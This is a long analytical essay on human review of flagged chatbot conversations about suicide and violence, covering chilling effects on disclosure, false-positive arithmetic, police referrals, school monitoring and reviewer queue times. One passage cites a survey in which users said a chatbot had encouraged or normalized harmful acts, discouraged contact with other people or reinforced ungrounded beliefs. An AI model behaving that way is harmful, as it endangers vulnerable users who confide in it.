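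In *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) made a fairer comparison by handing out named and anonymous forms alternately to British personnel in Iraq, 611 of whom completed one. Probable PTSD appeared on 1.7 percent of the named forms and 4.8 percent of the anonymous ones, but this result rests on only 20 people, five with named forms and fifteen with anonymous ones. For common mental disorders, the figures were 18.1 and 22.9 percent, a proportionally smaller difference that could have been due to chance. These soldiers had less to fear than the Americans, because the researchers had promised not to tell commanders or refer anyone for care, whichever form they filled in. The PTSD result therefore raises the possibility that having to give a name may be enough to change some people's answers.

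A telephone call may have a similar effect. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* mentions a study in which nearly 60 percent of people who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a phone interview less than a day later. Suicidal thoughts come and go, so some of these people probably told the truth both times. Still, going from an app to a phone interview with a person is more like escalation than filling out a second form is.

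*It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), by Matthew Blanchard and Barry Farber, draws on short essays from 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, chiefly involuntary hospitalization, which clients expected even for mild thoughts. Shame was the second most common reason. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled. Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits* (2018) reports research that found a similar fear among patients who had seen a doctor before a suicide attempt.

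Blanchard and Farber spoke only to people who had concealed suicidal thoughts, so their sample can't show how common concealment is. Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, surveyed 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had had suicidal thoughts. The share who had at some point hidden them from a clinician ranged from 7.2 percent in Taiwan to 48.2 percent in the United States. In a survey described in Life in Mind's *Non disclosing youth*, 39 percent of 513 young Australians with suicidal thoughts who had been in therapy had never told their clinician about them. The most common reason for concealment in the international study was "negative internal experiences," a category about feelings rather than consequences. Many people would therefore stay silent even if disclosure carried no threat.

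### When the listener has to report

Mandatory reporting laws in the United States resemble escalation more closely, because they require some listeners to pass on what they hear. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues, 2019) analyzed answers from 2,462 adults waiting to chat with an advocate at the National Domestic Violence Hotline. Thirty-five percent had avoided asking at least one person for help because they feared a report. They often avoided friends and relatives, some of whom do have a legal duty to report, since 18 states and Puerto Rico require every adult to report suspected child abuse or neglect.

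The most useful figures come from 341 survivors who had been warned about the duty to report. Of these, 60.7 percent changed what they shared. Among those who explained how, 32.8 percent said they withheld or misrepresented what had happened, and 22.7 percent said they gave up on seeking help, either from the person who warned them or from anyone. If those answers are typical of everyone who changed what they shared, the warning led about 14 percent of those warned to give up on seeking that help.

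The survivors were recalling real decisions, so their answers are stronger evidence than the students' intentions. The answers may still understate the problem, because a hotline survey misses anyone too frightened to contact the hotline. On the other hand, a report under these laws can bring the police or child protection services into a survivor's home, which chatbot escalation usually won't do. The study is still relevant to Hanna, because many survivors feared that their partner would be arrested and then retaliate, and she might well fear the same if a reviewer took her account of her partner seriously.

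After a California court ruled in *Tarasoff* that therapists had a duty to protect people their patients threatened, states adopted different versions of the rule at different times. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) used these differences to estimate that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised the homicide rate by about 5 percent. This may be because the laws led some patients to avoid treatment that would have kept them from violence.

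Edwards measured homicides, not what patients told their therapists, so the study doesn't directly show that patients said less. Therapists might have changed their behavior too, for instance by avoiding patients who seemed dangerous. In an earlier article, *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, Edwards (2013) noted that a credible threat of reporting could change how professionals and patients deal with each other. States also don't adopt laws at random, and homicide has many causes, so one statistical study of it is limited evidence about chatbots.

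Jonathon Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia has the advantage of measuring what people did online rather than asking them about privacy. Penney found that traffic to articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about US government surveillance became news. Readers had apparently changed their behavior. But reading about terrorism is very different from confiding in someone, and page counts don't show who stayed away or whether they read about the subject elsewhere.

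### What carries over to chatbots

The clients' motive for holding back applies to chatbot users better than the numbers do. A therapist can start a hospital admission, while a reviewer who reads an adult's chat about self-harm usually has far less power over what happens to her, so a well-informed user would have less to fear. But Blanchard and Farber thought that clients might have exaggerated ideas of what disclosure leads to, and chatbot users may understand the process even less. In the 2025 interviews, 17 of the 21 people had only vague notions of what happened to their data.

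Chatbot users may also react more strongly to human involvement, because many chose a machine to avoid it. *Alexa, Are You My Doctor?*, a law review note, quotes research in which people who thought they were talking to a computer feared disclosure less, and showed sadness more intensely, than people who thought a human controlled it. A reviewer who might read the chat later is different from a human controlling the replies, but if someone opens up because they think nobody is there, learning about the reviewer removes part of their reason for doing so.

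People still confide in chatbots, which is decent evidence that the chilling effect of human review is small at present. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. Eleven of the 21 people whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed in 2024 took no precautions. Seven of those eleven recognized a possible harm but put immediate relief first, and five thought protection was futile.

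How long the effect stays small depends on why people keep talking. People who know about the risk and accept it will probably go on confiding, but those who have never heard of human review might stop after a single news story. Of the 21 interviewees, 13 had never read a privacy policy. A company that depended on users not knowing about review would have an incentive to keep its notices obscure, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to inform people.

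Some users want a person to notice them, and the prospect of review makes them say more. Among the warned survivors who explained how they changed what they shared, 2.5 percent told everything in order to trigger a report, and one said the warning helped them "decide to finally report it." But about nine people in that survey gave up on seeking help for every one who set out to trigger a report. Hanna might type something alarming in the half-formed hope that somebody will step in. Under OpenAI's published process, though, the reviewer doesn't talk to the user, so Hanna might be hoping for a kind of help that isn't available.

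### How much silence escalation can afford

A simple model shows what the argument turns on. Take a group of users who are at risk. The prospect of review makes a share *c* of them fall silent, and each loses *l*, the value of the help that speaking freely would have brought. Reviewers see a share *p* of the rest, and each person whose chat they see gains *b* on average. Compared with having no escalation, the group gains only if

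(1 − *c*) × *p* × *b* > *c* × *l*

or, after rearranging, if *c* is below *pb* / (*l* + *pb*).

Suppose reviewers see 1 percent of those who keep talking, and each escalation does ten times as much good as one person's silence does harm. The break-even value of *c* is then 0.1 divided by 1.1, or about 9 percent. In a group of 10,000, about 900 people would fall silent and lose 900*l* in total. Reviewers would see 91 of the other 9,100, and those 91 would gain 910*l* in total, which is close to the loss.

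The answer moves a great deal with the inputs, all of which are illustrative:

| Share escalated (*p*) | Benefit of an escalation relative to the loss from silence (*b*/*l*) | Break-even share falling silent (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1% |
| 1% | 2 | 2% |
| 1% | 10 | 9% |
| 5% | 10 | 33% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% |

Escalating five times as many people is probably worse than making each escalation five times as useful, although the two are equivalent in the formula, where *p* and *b* appear only as a product. The extra cases would tend to be weaker, which lowers the average benefit, and more users would hear of someone whose chat a stranger had read, which raises *c*.

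None of the studies measures *c* directly. Peterkin and colleagues' 48.2 percent for the United States is much too high, because it includes everyone who ever hid suicidal thoughts for any reason. The 14 percent from the hotline survey is closer, but it applies only to people who had heard a warning. If every at-risk user knew about review and 14 percent fell silent, with *p* still at 1 percent, an escalation would have to do about 16 times as much good as silence does harm. If only a fifth of them knew, *c* would be 2.8 percent and the required ratio would drop to about 3. The case for escalation therefore looks strongest when few users know about review, which is uncomfortable for a company that intends to be open about it.

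The loss from silence is just as uncertain. In *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*, Blanchard surveyed 107 clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts. A quarter believed this had hurt their progress, and most reported no effect. That suggests a small *l*, though these clients were still seeing a therapist and couldn't know how therapy would have gone if they had disclosed the thoughts. People whose only support is AI could lose far more by falling silent. They made up 16.3 percent of those Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed, and 70 percent of them had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

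For some users, *l* might be negative. In the same survey, 54 percent said a chatbot had at least once encouraged or normalized something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. A user who stops confiding in such a chatbot could be better off, particularly if she tells a friend instead.

The benefit *b* depends mostly on what a reviewer can do. An alert to a supportive parent might help a teenager a great deal. For an adult like Hanna, whom a reviewer has few ways to help, *b* may be close to zero, so almost any drop in what people disclose would outweigh it. Because *b* is an average, it also includes cases where a review leads to an unwanted police visit or hospital stay. If the harm in those cases outweighs the good in the others, escalation does more harm than good even when nobody says less.

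The model also assumes that the people reviewers could help are no more likely than anyone else to stop talking. If half of them stopped, with *p* at 1 percent and *b* at ten times *l*, escalation would do more harm than good once more than about 4.5 percent of everyone else stopped talking, down from about 9 percent. The lukewarm scores among Varadarajan and colleagues' highest-risk participants make some difference between the groups plausible, although someone who is lukewarm about a handoff may still keep talking.

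## Stigma, mistaken flags and what can follow a review

People who hide suicidal thoughts from a therapist often fear being hospitalized or looked down on. How realistic those fears are for a chatbot user depends on who learns that a conversation was flagged, how often flags are wrong, and how parents, police and doctors respond.

### Kinds of stigma

The psychologist Patrick Corrigan set out the usual distinctions in *How Stigma Interferes With Mental Health Care* (2004). Public stigma is how people treat someone because they believe stereotypes about her group, as when a landlord turns Hanna down because he thinks suicidal people are unstable. Self-stigma occurs when she believes the stereotypes herself and loses self-respect or confidence. Label avoidance means staying away from help to keep from being labeled.

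In 2015, Sarah Clement and colleagues reviewed 144 studies with 90,189 participants to see how much stigma deters people from seeking help. The median association was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Stigma ranked fourth among the barriers people named, and the most common stigma-related worry was that someone would find out. Self-stigma and shame about being in treatment were the kinds most often linked to seeking less help. Most of this evidence is correlational, so some of the association may run the other way or come from a third cause, such as the severity of the illness.

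Suppose a reviewer decides that Hanna is "suicidal" and nobody else ever learns of it. This is about as weak as public stigma gets, because he may privately think less of her but will never employ her, rent her a flat or sit across from her at a family dinner. She can't stigmatize herself over a judgment she never hears. Label avoidance, however, can happen without any review, as long as people expect one. A label that stays with the reviewer therefore does little harm to the person labeled and mostly harms people who keep quiet to avoid it.

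### How a label spreads

The label can remain in the company's records after the review. OpenAI has its reviewers consider patterns of behavior over time, which requires some record of earlier behavior. A reviewer can also give a flag low priority without dismissing or erasing it.

Software can also write notes about a user. OpenAI has tested "safety summaries," which give ChatGPT safety-relevant context to use in its replies. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factuality. These averages don't show how many summaries contained a serious error. A note that wrongly recorded that Hanna had a plan could change how the assistant treated her for some time, and she would have no obvious way to correct it.

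A ban tells the user herself about the label. OpenAI says its bans make clear to people that they "have crossed a line." That message is fair to someone who has threatened an ex-partner, but it would be cruel to someone flagged by mistake. Nichole Fairbrother and Sheila Woody found in 2008 that close to half of the new mothers they studied had experienced unwanted thoughts of deliberately harming their baby. Clinicians generally treat such thoughts as a source of distress, not a sign of intent. A mother who confides one to a chatbot is probably already horrified by it, and a ban for violence would seem to confirm her fear that she is dangerous.

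A parent who learns that a teenager's account was paused over violence, but can't read the chats, has to guess whether the child was planning something or writing a horror story. Some parents will punish the child before asking. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. The company already alerts parents of teenagers with linked accounts about bans and is working on alerts about these pauses.

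An adult who names a trusted contact at least chooses who will hear about her, but she chooses in advance, and circumstances can change. If Hanna had named her partner when their relationship was better, an alert would now go to the man she was complaining about.

A label can spread furthest through police records. In November 2013, US border officers at Toronto's airport turned back a Canadian woman, citing her 2012 hospital stay for depression. Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, investigated and reported in 2014 that Toronto police had routinely entered suicide attempts in a national police database that US border officials could search. Other police forces in the province used discretion. The officers who responded to these emergencies were presumably trying to help, and the harm came later, from people who saw only the database entry.

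### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly mistaken flags when the risk it looks for is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15 percent of active users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

Assume, for illustration, that software flags 90 percent of those users and mistakenly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users:

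- 1,350 of the 1,500 users with signs of planning are flagged correctly
- 9,985 of the other 998,500 are flagged by mistake
- the positive predictive value is 1,350 divided by 11,335, or about 12 percent

The software classifies 99 percent of users correctly, but it still produces about seven mistaken flags for every correct one, because users without the risk outnumber those with it by more than 600 to one.

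The result is much worse if the company wants to find people about to attempt suicide. Suppose one user in 100,000 is in that position. Software with the same error rates would correctly flag 9 people in a million and mistakenly flag about 10,000, for a positive predictive value of about 0.1 percent. The assumed rate is roughly realistic for an attempt within the next day. A US government survey estimated that 1.5 million adults attempted suicide in 2023, an average of between one and two per 100,000 adults per day. Chatbot users may differ from American adults in general.

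Another way to see this is through odds:

odds after a flag = odds before it × (share of real cases flagged ÷ share of other users flagged)

With 90 percent and 1 percent, a flag multiplies the odds by 90. This is strong evidence by most standards. But 90 times a very small number can still be small, and the only remedy within the software is to flag far fewer people by mistake:

| Other users flagged by mistake (illustrative) | Positive predictive value for signs of planning | Positive predictive value for an imminent attempt |
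|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 57% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 93% | 8% |

The top row is probably too pessimistic for any system that sends its flags to people. With 900 million weekly users, its assumptions would lead to about ten million flags a week, more than any plausible staff could read. A company could make the software stricter or add a second filter, but stricter software also misses more people. OpenAI acknowledges this tradeoff in a footnote, comparing it to testing for rare diseases and writing that to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, "we have to tolerate some false positives."

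The assumption that software catches 90 percent of real cases may be too optimistic, as the missing parental alerts in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests suggest. OpenAI disputes this evidence. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), it said that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and that most of the tests may have finished before then. Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organization, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered any alerts.

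Lower detection wouldn't change the positive predictive value much. If software caught only half of the users with signs of planning, the figure would fall from 12 to 7 percent. The larger change would be that users' loss of privacy brought less benefit, since strangers could read nearly as many conversations while half of the people at risk went unnoticed.

Hanna has passing thoughts of suicide and no plan, so flagging her would be correct if the system looks for any suicidal thinking and mistaken if it looks only for planning or an imminent attempt. A company can therefore improve its reported accuracy by broadening what the system looks for, without helping anyone. The 12 percent figure has a similar weakness, because it starts from OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of planning. OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can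 change the estimate considerably.

### How well anyone predicts suicide

Psychiatry has had the same problem for decades and has better data on it. A 2019 review in *JAMA Psychiatry* by Bradley Belsher and colleagues examined 64 suicide prediction models from 17 studies covering more than 14 million people. Most of the models classified people well overall. But in most of those that predicted death by suicide, at least 99 of every 100 people marked as high-risk did not die by suicide during the period studied (a positive predictive value of 1 percent or less).

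Suicide and self-harm remain hard to predict, even with machine learning. A 2025 review in *PLOS Medicine* by Matthew Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of machine-learning models, covering more than 35 million medical records. About 6 percent of the people the models classed as high-risk later died by suicide, and fewer than 20 percent returned to a health service for self-harm. More than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide had been classed as low-risk.

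These models mostly use medical records to predict risk months or years ahead, while software that scans chats works from what the user is writing now. A user who writes that she has finished her goodbye letters gives much stronger evidence of risk than a list of past diagnoses does, so chat-based flags will probably do better when users are explicit. But chats also often contain song lyrics, role-play and questions asked on behalf of a friend, which are rare in medical records and can trigger mistaken flags.

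The reviews also don't show that everyone counted as a false positive was fine. A person can be desperate, make no suicide attempt and still be grateful that someone asked. A low positive predictive value is tolerable if the response to a flag is an offer of support, because an unnecessary offer does little harm, but it is alarming if the response is to send the police.

### Welfare checks, crisis lines and hospitals

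Facebook began using software in 2017 to find posts that suggested suicide risk, and its staff asked police to do welfare checks on some of the users, which meant visiting them to see whether they were safe. The *New York Times* obtained several police reports on such visits in 2018. In one case, a woman told the officer that she wasn't suicidal, but the officer took her to a hospital for an evaluation. The officer may have been right to be cautious, but the woman's account of what she meant carried little weight once Facebook had alerted the police.

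Most welfare checks end without injury, though nobody keeps a reliable national count in the United States. In the *Washington Post*'s database of fatal police shootings, about one in five of the people killed had shown signs of mental illness. The figure covers every kind of encounter, so it doesn't measure the danger of a visit to a suicidal person. Still, it shows why someone in crisis might reasonably fear armed officers, particularly if earlier dealings with the police went badly. A check could also put Hanna in danger from her controlling partner, who would be at home when officers came to ask about suicide and would then want to know what she had been telling people.

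Crisis lines can send the police too. OpenAI directs American users to 988, whose counselors may call emergency services without the caller's consent if they believe a life is in immediate danger. The line's operators have said that fewer than 2 percent of calls lead to an emergency dispatch, and some of those callers agree to it. The share is much higher among callers at imminent risk. In a 2016 study of 491 such calls by Madelyn Gould and colleagues, counselors sent help without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter of them. A company that only shows a phone number can therefore truthfully say that it refers nobody to the police for self-harm, although calling that number sometimes leads to a police visit after a counselor has talked to the caller.

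A visit may end in involuntary hospitalization, which can save the life of someone in acute danger. But the best recent evidence suggests that it does harm in borderline cases. That evidence comes from *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), in which Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy examined records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. People brought in for evaluation there see whichever doctor is on duty, and some doctors commit patients much more readily than others. One patient can therefore be committed and a similar one not because they arrived at different hours, so comparing the two is close to a random experiment.

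For patients about whom doctors would disagree, hospitalization nearly doubled the chance of being charged with a violent crime and more than doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose in the three months after the evaluation. Emanuel and colleagues found signs that the stay disrupted these patients' housing and earnings, which may partly explain the increases.

The study covers one county, and deaths within three months are rare enough that the size of that effect is uncertain. It also provides no evidence about patients whom every doctor would admit. But the borderline patients were ill enough that someone brought them in for an emergency evaluation. A user flagged by software and then by a reviewer who has never met her will often be in less danger than those patients were. If commitment harms borderline patients, it is hard to see why it would help someone with a weaker case for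 commitment.

### False alarms in schools

American schools have for years used software to monitor what students write, so they offer the closest thing to a track record. Many use Gaggle, which scans students' school accounts. When the software flags something, Gaggle's staff review it and decide whether to alert the school. OpenAI follows the same order, with escalation first and then referral.

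The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that the software had produced more than 1,200 alerts over ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. If the officials were right, the positive predictive value was a little over a third, though the alerts covered much more than suicide risk. That is higher than the illustrative 12 percent, as one would expect after human screening.

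The consequences for students could be severe. After friends teased a thirteen-year-old girl in Tennessee by calling her Mexican, she replied in a school chat with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her family's lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and time at an alternative school. The AP also found that in Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalization.

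Some of those 72 students may have been in real danger, and school officials told the AP that monitoring had saved lives. The published numbers are not enough to confirm or refute that claim. State law also contributed a lot to the Tennessee case, because it requires schools to treat threats of mass violence very strictly, and an AI company dealing with adults has more freedom. The case is still relevant to AI companies because anyone who saw the whole conversation could have read the girl's joke in context, and people at several stages could have stopped the case before she was put in a cell.

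Stored alerts can also leak. Earlier in 2025, reporters from the AP and the *Seattle Times* asked a school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records about its monitoring, and the district accidentally gave them almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents. The students had written about subjects including depression, suicide and family trouble.

### The farmer in Espírito Santo

OpenAI's best-documented police referral outside North America put the Brazilian farmer in custody for 54 days. Police in Espírito Santo state arrested him on June 19, 2026, in the countryside near São Gabriel da Palha, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Homem é preso por planejar morte de filho para não pagar pensão* (2026). They suspected him of planning to kill his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support. Coutinho's *Como a IA ajudou a prender um pai que planejava a morte* (2026) reports that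 he was also suspected of planning attacks on schools and churches.

The case for the referral is strong if the accusation is true. Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho* reports that the father was arrested one day before he meant to kill his son. Few people would want a company that had read such messages to keep quiet because they were private.

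Rijo, citing a Kyrgyz news site's summary of BBC reporting, writes that the farmer denies guilt and that his lawyer objects that OpenAI left out ChatGPT's replies. The farmer went home on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son.

If the lawyer is right, investigators lacked evidence that could have strengthened or weakened the case against the farmer. ChatGPT's replies would show whether it or the farmer introduced an idea, whether it treated the exchange as fiction, and whether he persisted after it urged him to stop. "Yes, on Saturday" means little without the question before it. The lawyer has an obvious interest in claiming that the replies were missing. OpenAI's reviewers presumably saw both sides of the conversation before they made the referral, but a court can't rely on context that only the company has seen.

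Neither his arrest nor his release shows whether the flag was correct. Courts often release people who are awaiting trial. Whatever a court decides, much of the damage to his name is already done. Brazilian headlines in June presented the plan as fact, and the one in Bahia Notícias invited readers to look at the messages. Within weeks, chats that the farmer may have thought nobody would read had gone from a company to two governments and then to the public.

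### What 200 referrals leave out

When OpenAI announced its more than 200 police referrals for the third quarter of 2026, it wrote that they were making "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots." Rijo notes that it supported this claim with links to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida.

The Florida case appears to be the one reported in The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. A 25-year-old former financial analyst told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and recorded the places she often went. He was sentenced to eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring. This looks like a correct flag and a referral that helped his ex-girlfriend.

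However, these cases provide little evidence about the third quarter. Brazilian police made their arrest on June 19, so OpenAI must have made that referral in the second quarter or earlier. The Florida messages date from March, so OpenAI probably made that referral before the third quarter too. OpenAI also chose both cases to illustrate its success, so they can't show how its other referrals turned out.

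The total does show that referrals to the police over violence are rare. OpenAI has more than 900 million users, so that is about one referral for every 4.5 million users in the quarter. The total evidently excludes reports about child sexual exploitation, since OpenAI sent 126,597 of those to the US clearinghouse for such reports in the first half of the year.

The total doesn't show how many people OpenAI referred to the police by mistake. A hypothetical 20 mistakes in 200 referrals would fit what the company has published, and so would 180. OpenAI also gave no figure for an earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether referrals are rising. Its promised safety report could answer some of these questions by giving the number of conversations reviewed, the number referred and what the police concluded about each referral.

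There are reasons to expect the number to grow. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that OpenAI decided against a referral months before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in which eight people died. At the time, the company required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" before making a referral. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI has since changed its policy and says it would refer the same conversations today, though the change is voluntary and the company could reverse it at any time.

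A lower threshold will probably catch some real plots that the old one missed. It will also flag more people who never meant what they typed, because mass shooters are far rarer than users who write angrily about violence. That may well be worth it to prevent a massacre. But a company under pressure will find it easier to count missed plots than mistaken flags, because the families at Tumbler Ridge are named and their case is public, while someone who gets a mistaken police visit usually remains unknown.

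### When a reviewer dismisses the flag

A defender of escalation can accept this arithmetic and still be unconcerned, because most mistaken flags never lead to a police visit or hospitalization. A reviewer reads for a few minutes, sees, for example, that the user is writing a novel, and closes the case without the user ever knowing. Human review exists to catch such mistakes.

This is mostly right for a single flag. If the reviewer keeps the judgment to himself, the user faces almost no stigma and nothing else in her life changes. But a stranger has still read her private thoughts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* opens with Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

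The reply is weaker for flags in bulk. In the illustrative million users, reviewers would have to dismiss 9,985 mistaken flags. If they dismissed 99 percent of these and never dismissed a real case, which is surely better than people manage, about 100 mistaken flags would remain. That is tolerable beside the 1,350 users who do show signs of planning. But if the aim is to find the 9 people about to attempt suicide, the mistaken flags outnumber them by eleven to one, and these are the cases that might end in the most burdensome interventions. How many mistakes reviewers actually remove is therefore critical, and they have a motive to be cautious about dismissing flags, since a case they wrongly dismiss may end up in the news.

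Dismissed flags can also add up for one person. A user who writes dark fiction, or who spends months working through an old trauma, may trigger the software every few weeks. Five dismissals should make the sixth flag less alarming, because five reviewers found nothing. But the earlier flags could look like a pattern of behavior if the reviewer's screen shows them without the reasons they were dismissed.

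## Review capacity and the wait for a decision

Reviewers must read a mistaken flag before dismissing it, and everyone behind it in the queue waits while they do. The length of the wait depends on how many flags the software raises, how many reviewers the company employs and, more than one might expect, how much spare capacity the team has.

### How many reviewers it would take

At OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 percent, the more than 900 million weekly users counted in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) would include about 1.35 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reviewer reads one conversation from each of them, spends five minutes on it and can manage 30 hours of reading a week:

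- 1.35 million conversations at 5 minutes each take 112,500 hours
- 112,500 hours divided by 30 is 3,750 reviewers

These reviewers would have time only for correct flags. If the software raised about seven mistaken flags for every correct one, as in the earlier illustration, the company would need roughly 28,000 reviewers. With a tenth as many mistaken flags, it would need about 5,900. The number of users is also growing, and Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* puts it at more than 1 billion a week by September 2026. That would raise the original 3,750 reviewers to nearly 4,200.

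Five minutes is a guess, and probably too low if reviewers are supposed to look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns over time.

OpenAI's actual review load must be far smaller, since the self-harm reviews it has described cover only linked teenagers and adults with a trusted contact. A team of 50 working at the same pace could read 18,000 conversations a week, or 1.3 percent of the 1.35 million. The team would also have to cover nights and weekends, and keeping one person reading for all 168 hours of the week takes between five and six reviewers.

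### What is known about the actual teams

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that "a small team" reviewed threats to others, and in May 2026 it used the same words for the people who check alerts to trusted contacts. It hasn't given a number. Lauren Jonas, the company's head of youth and families, said in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that full-time employees review all flagged content before a parent hears about it, and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt. Jonas then told CNN that OpenAI had enough staff to do this.

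Josh Golin, who runs the children's online safety nonprofit Fairplay, found that hard to believe. He asked how many chats OpenAI flags and reviews each day, how many people review them, and how long they spend on each one. With those numbers, anyone could check whether the one-hour aim is realistic.

The Pulitzer Center investigation of OpenAI's reviewers describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to go through. According to the headline, they read the darkest chats "too late to help."

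Better figures exist for other companies because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many human moderators they have for each official EU language. In the first reports, in 2023, TikTok listed about 6,100 moderators and X about 2,300. Moderating public posts is different work, but the comparison shows that a staff of 3,750, though expensive, would not be unheard of for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Cox's report on Project Lily showed that OpenAI can also hire many readers when it wants to.

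OpenAI published its own report for 2025 under the general articles of the EU Digital Services Act, not the article that requires a headcount by language. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that human oversight supplements the company's automated tools, but it doesn't give the number of reviewers. The letter says that OpenAI calculates its time to act for a broad category, such as the protection of minors, by taking the median of each subcategory and then the median of those medians, without weighting them by volume.

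This method can hide a long wait. Suppose a category had three groups of cases, with 10,000 cases at a median of 20 hours, ten at a median of one hour and five at a median of zero (which in these reports means 30 minutes or less). OpenAI would report one hour, the middle of the three medians, although about half the cases took 20 hours or more. The figures also probably leave out the wait when a reviewer reads a chat about suicide and closes the case, because the reviewer takes no action against the content or the account.

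### Why waits grow so suddenly

Suppose a team can clear 100 cases an hour and cases arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to a decision, in hours, is

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity and arrivals are both in cases per hour. The same model also gives the share of cases that take longer than an hour:

| Arrivals per hour | Average time to a decision | Share taking over an hour |
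|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 1 minute | practically none |
| 90 | 6 minutes | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 0.7% |
| 97 | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 99 | 1 hour | 37% |
| 105 | keeps growing | eventually everyone |

A review team can't save idle time for later, so a sudden rush leaves a backlog that only spare capacity can clear. If a team can review 100 cases an hour and 90 arrive each hour, it clears a backlog of twenty in two hours. If 99 arrive each hour, that takes twenty hours. If 105 arrive, the team falls five cases further behind every hour. After a week it has 840 unread cases, and a new case waits more than eight hours for the team to read those ahead of it.

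The model treats the team as one very fast reader, so it can give times shorter than a reviewer would need to read a case. It also assumes that cases arrive no more bunched together than chance would produce. Real cases surely bunch more than that, late in the evening or after a widely reported suicide, which makes real waits longer than those in the table.

A small change in policy can therefore make the wait much longer. If a team that receives 90 flags an hour gets 10 percent more, the average time to a decision rises from six minutes to an hour. In August 2026 OpenAI extended its parental alerts to eating disorders, and its reassessment of the thresholds for violence after Tumbler Ridge could add more flags. Both changes may well be right, but unless the company hires reviewers before the extra flags arrive, people already in the queue will wait longer.

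Specialization can also lengthen the wait. Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, told Engadget that American teenagers talk about distress differently from Dutch or Singaporean ones, so reviewers need to know the culture. That is a good argument for separate teams. But if the company splits its 100-an-hour team into ten teams that can each clear ten cases an hour and receive nine, the average wait for a decision is an hour by the formula, compared with six minutes for the single team.

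### Who waits longest

Reviewing urgent cases first greatly shortens the wait for those cases but lengthens it for the rest. If the software marks 20 of the overstretched team's 99 hourly arrivals as urgent, the model predicts that those 20 will reach a decision in little more than a minute on average, while the other 79 will take about 75 minutes instead of an hour. At 105 arrivals an hour, the overload would hardly affect urgent cases, but the backlog of other cases would keep growing.

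This may explain how Jonas and the Pulitzer Center could both be right. A company could meet its one-hour target for parents of linked teenagers while other cases piled up unread.

Sorting depends on the signals the software uses, and an urgent case that it wrongly marks as ordinary waits longer than it would have without sorting. This is most likely to happen to people who joke, use slang the software doesn't know, or soften their words because they expect someone to read them. If Hanna softens her message to say she has been "a bit low," her case goes to the back of the queue. A company can limit the delay by moving a case up once it has waited a certain time, but this takes capacity away from cases marked urgent.

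A company that doesn't hire enough reviewers to keep up has to choose which cases they read first. First come, first served works badly because reviewers then spend all their time on the oldest cases, for which help is most likely to come too late. If they read the newest first, most people at 105 arrivals an hour would get a decision within minutes, but about one in twenty would never get one.

### How long a suicidal crisis lasts

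An hour's wait for a decision is quick for a customer service department, but it may be too slow for a suicidal user, depending on how fast people move from a suicidal thought to an attempt.

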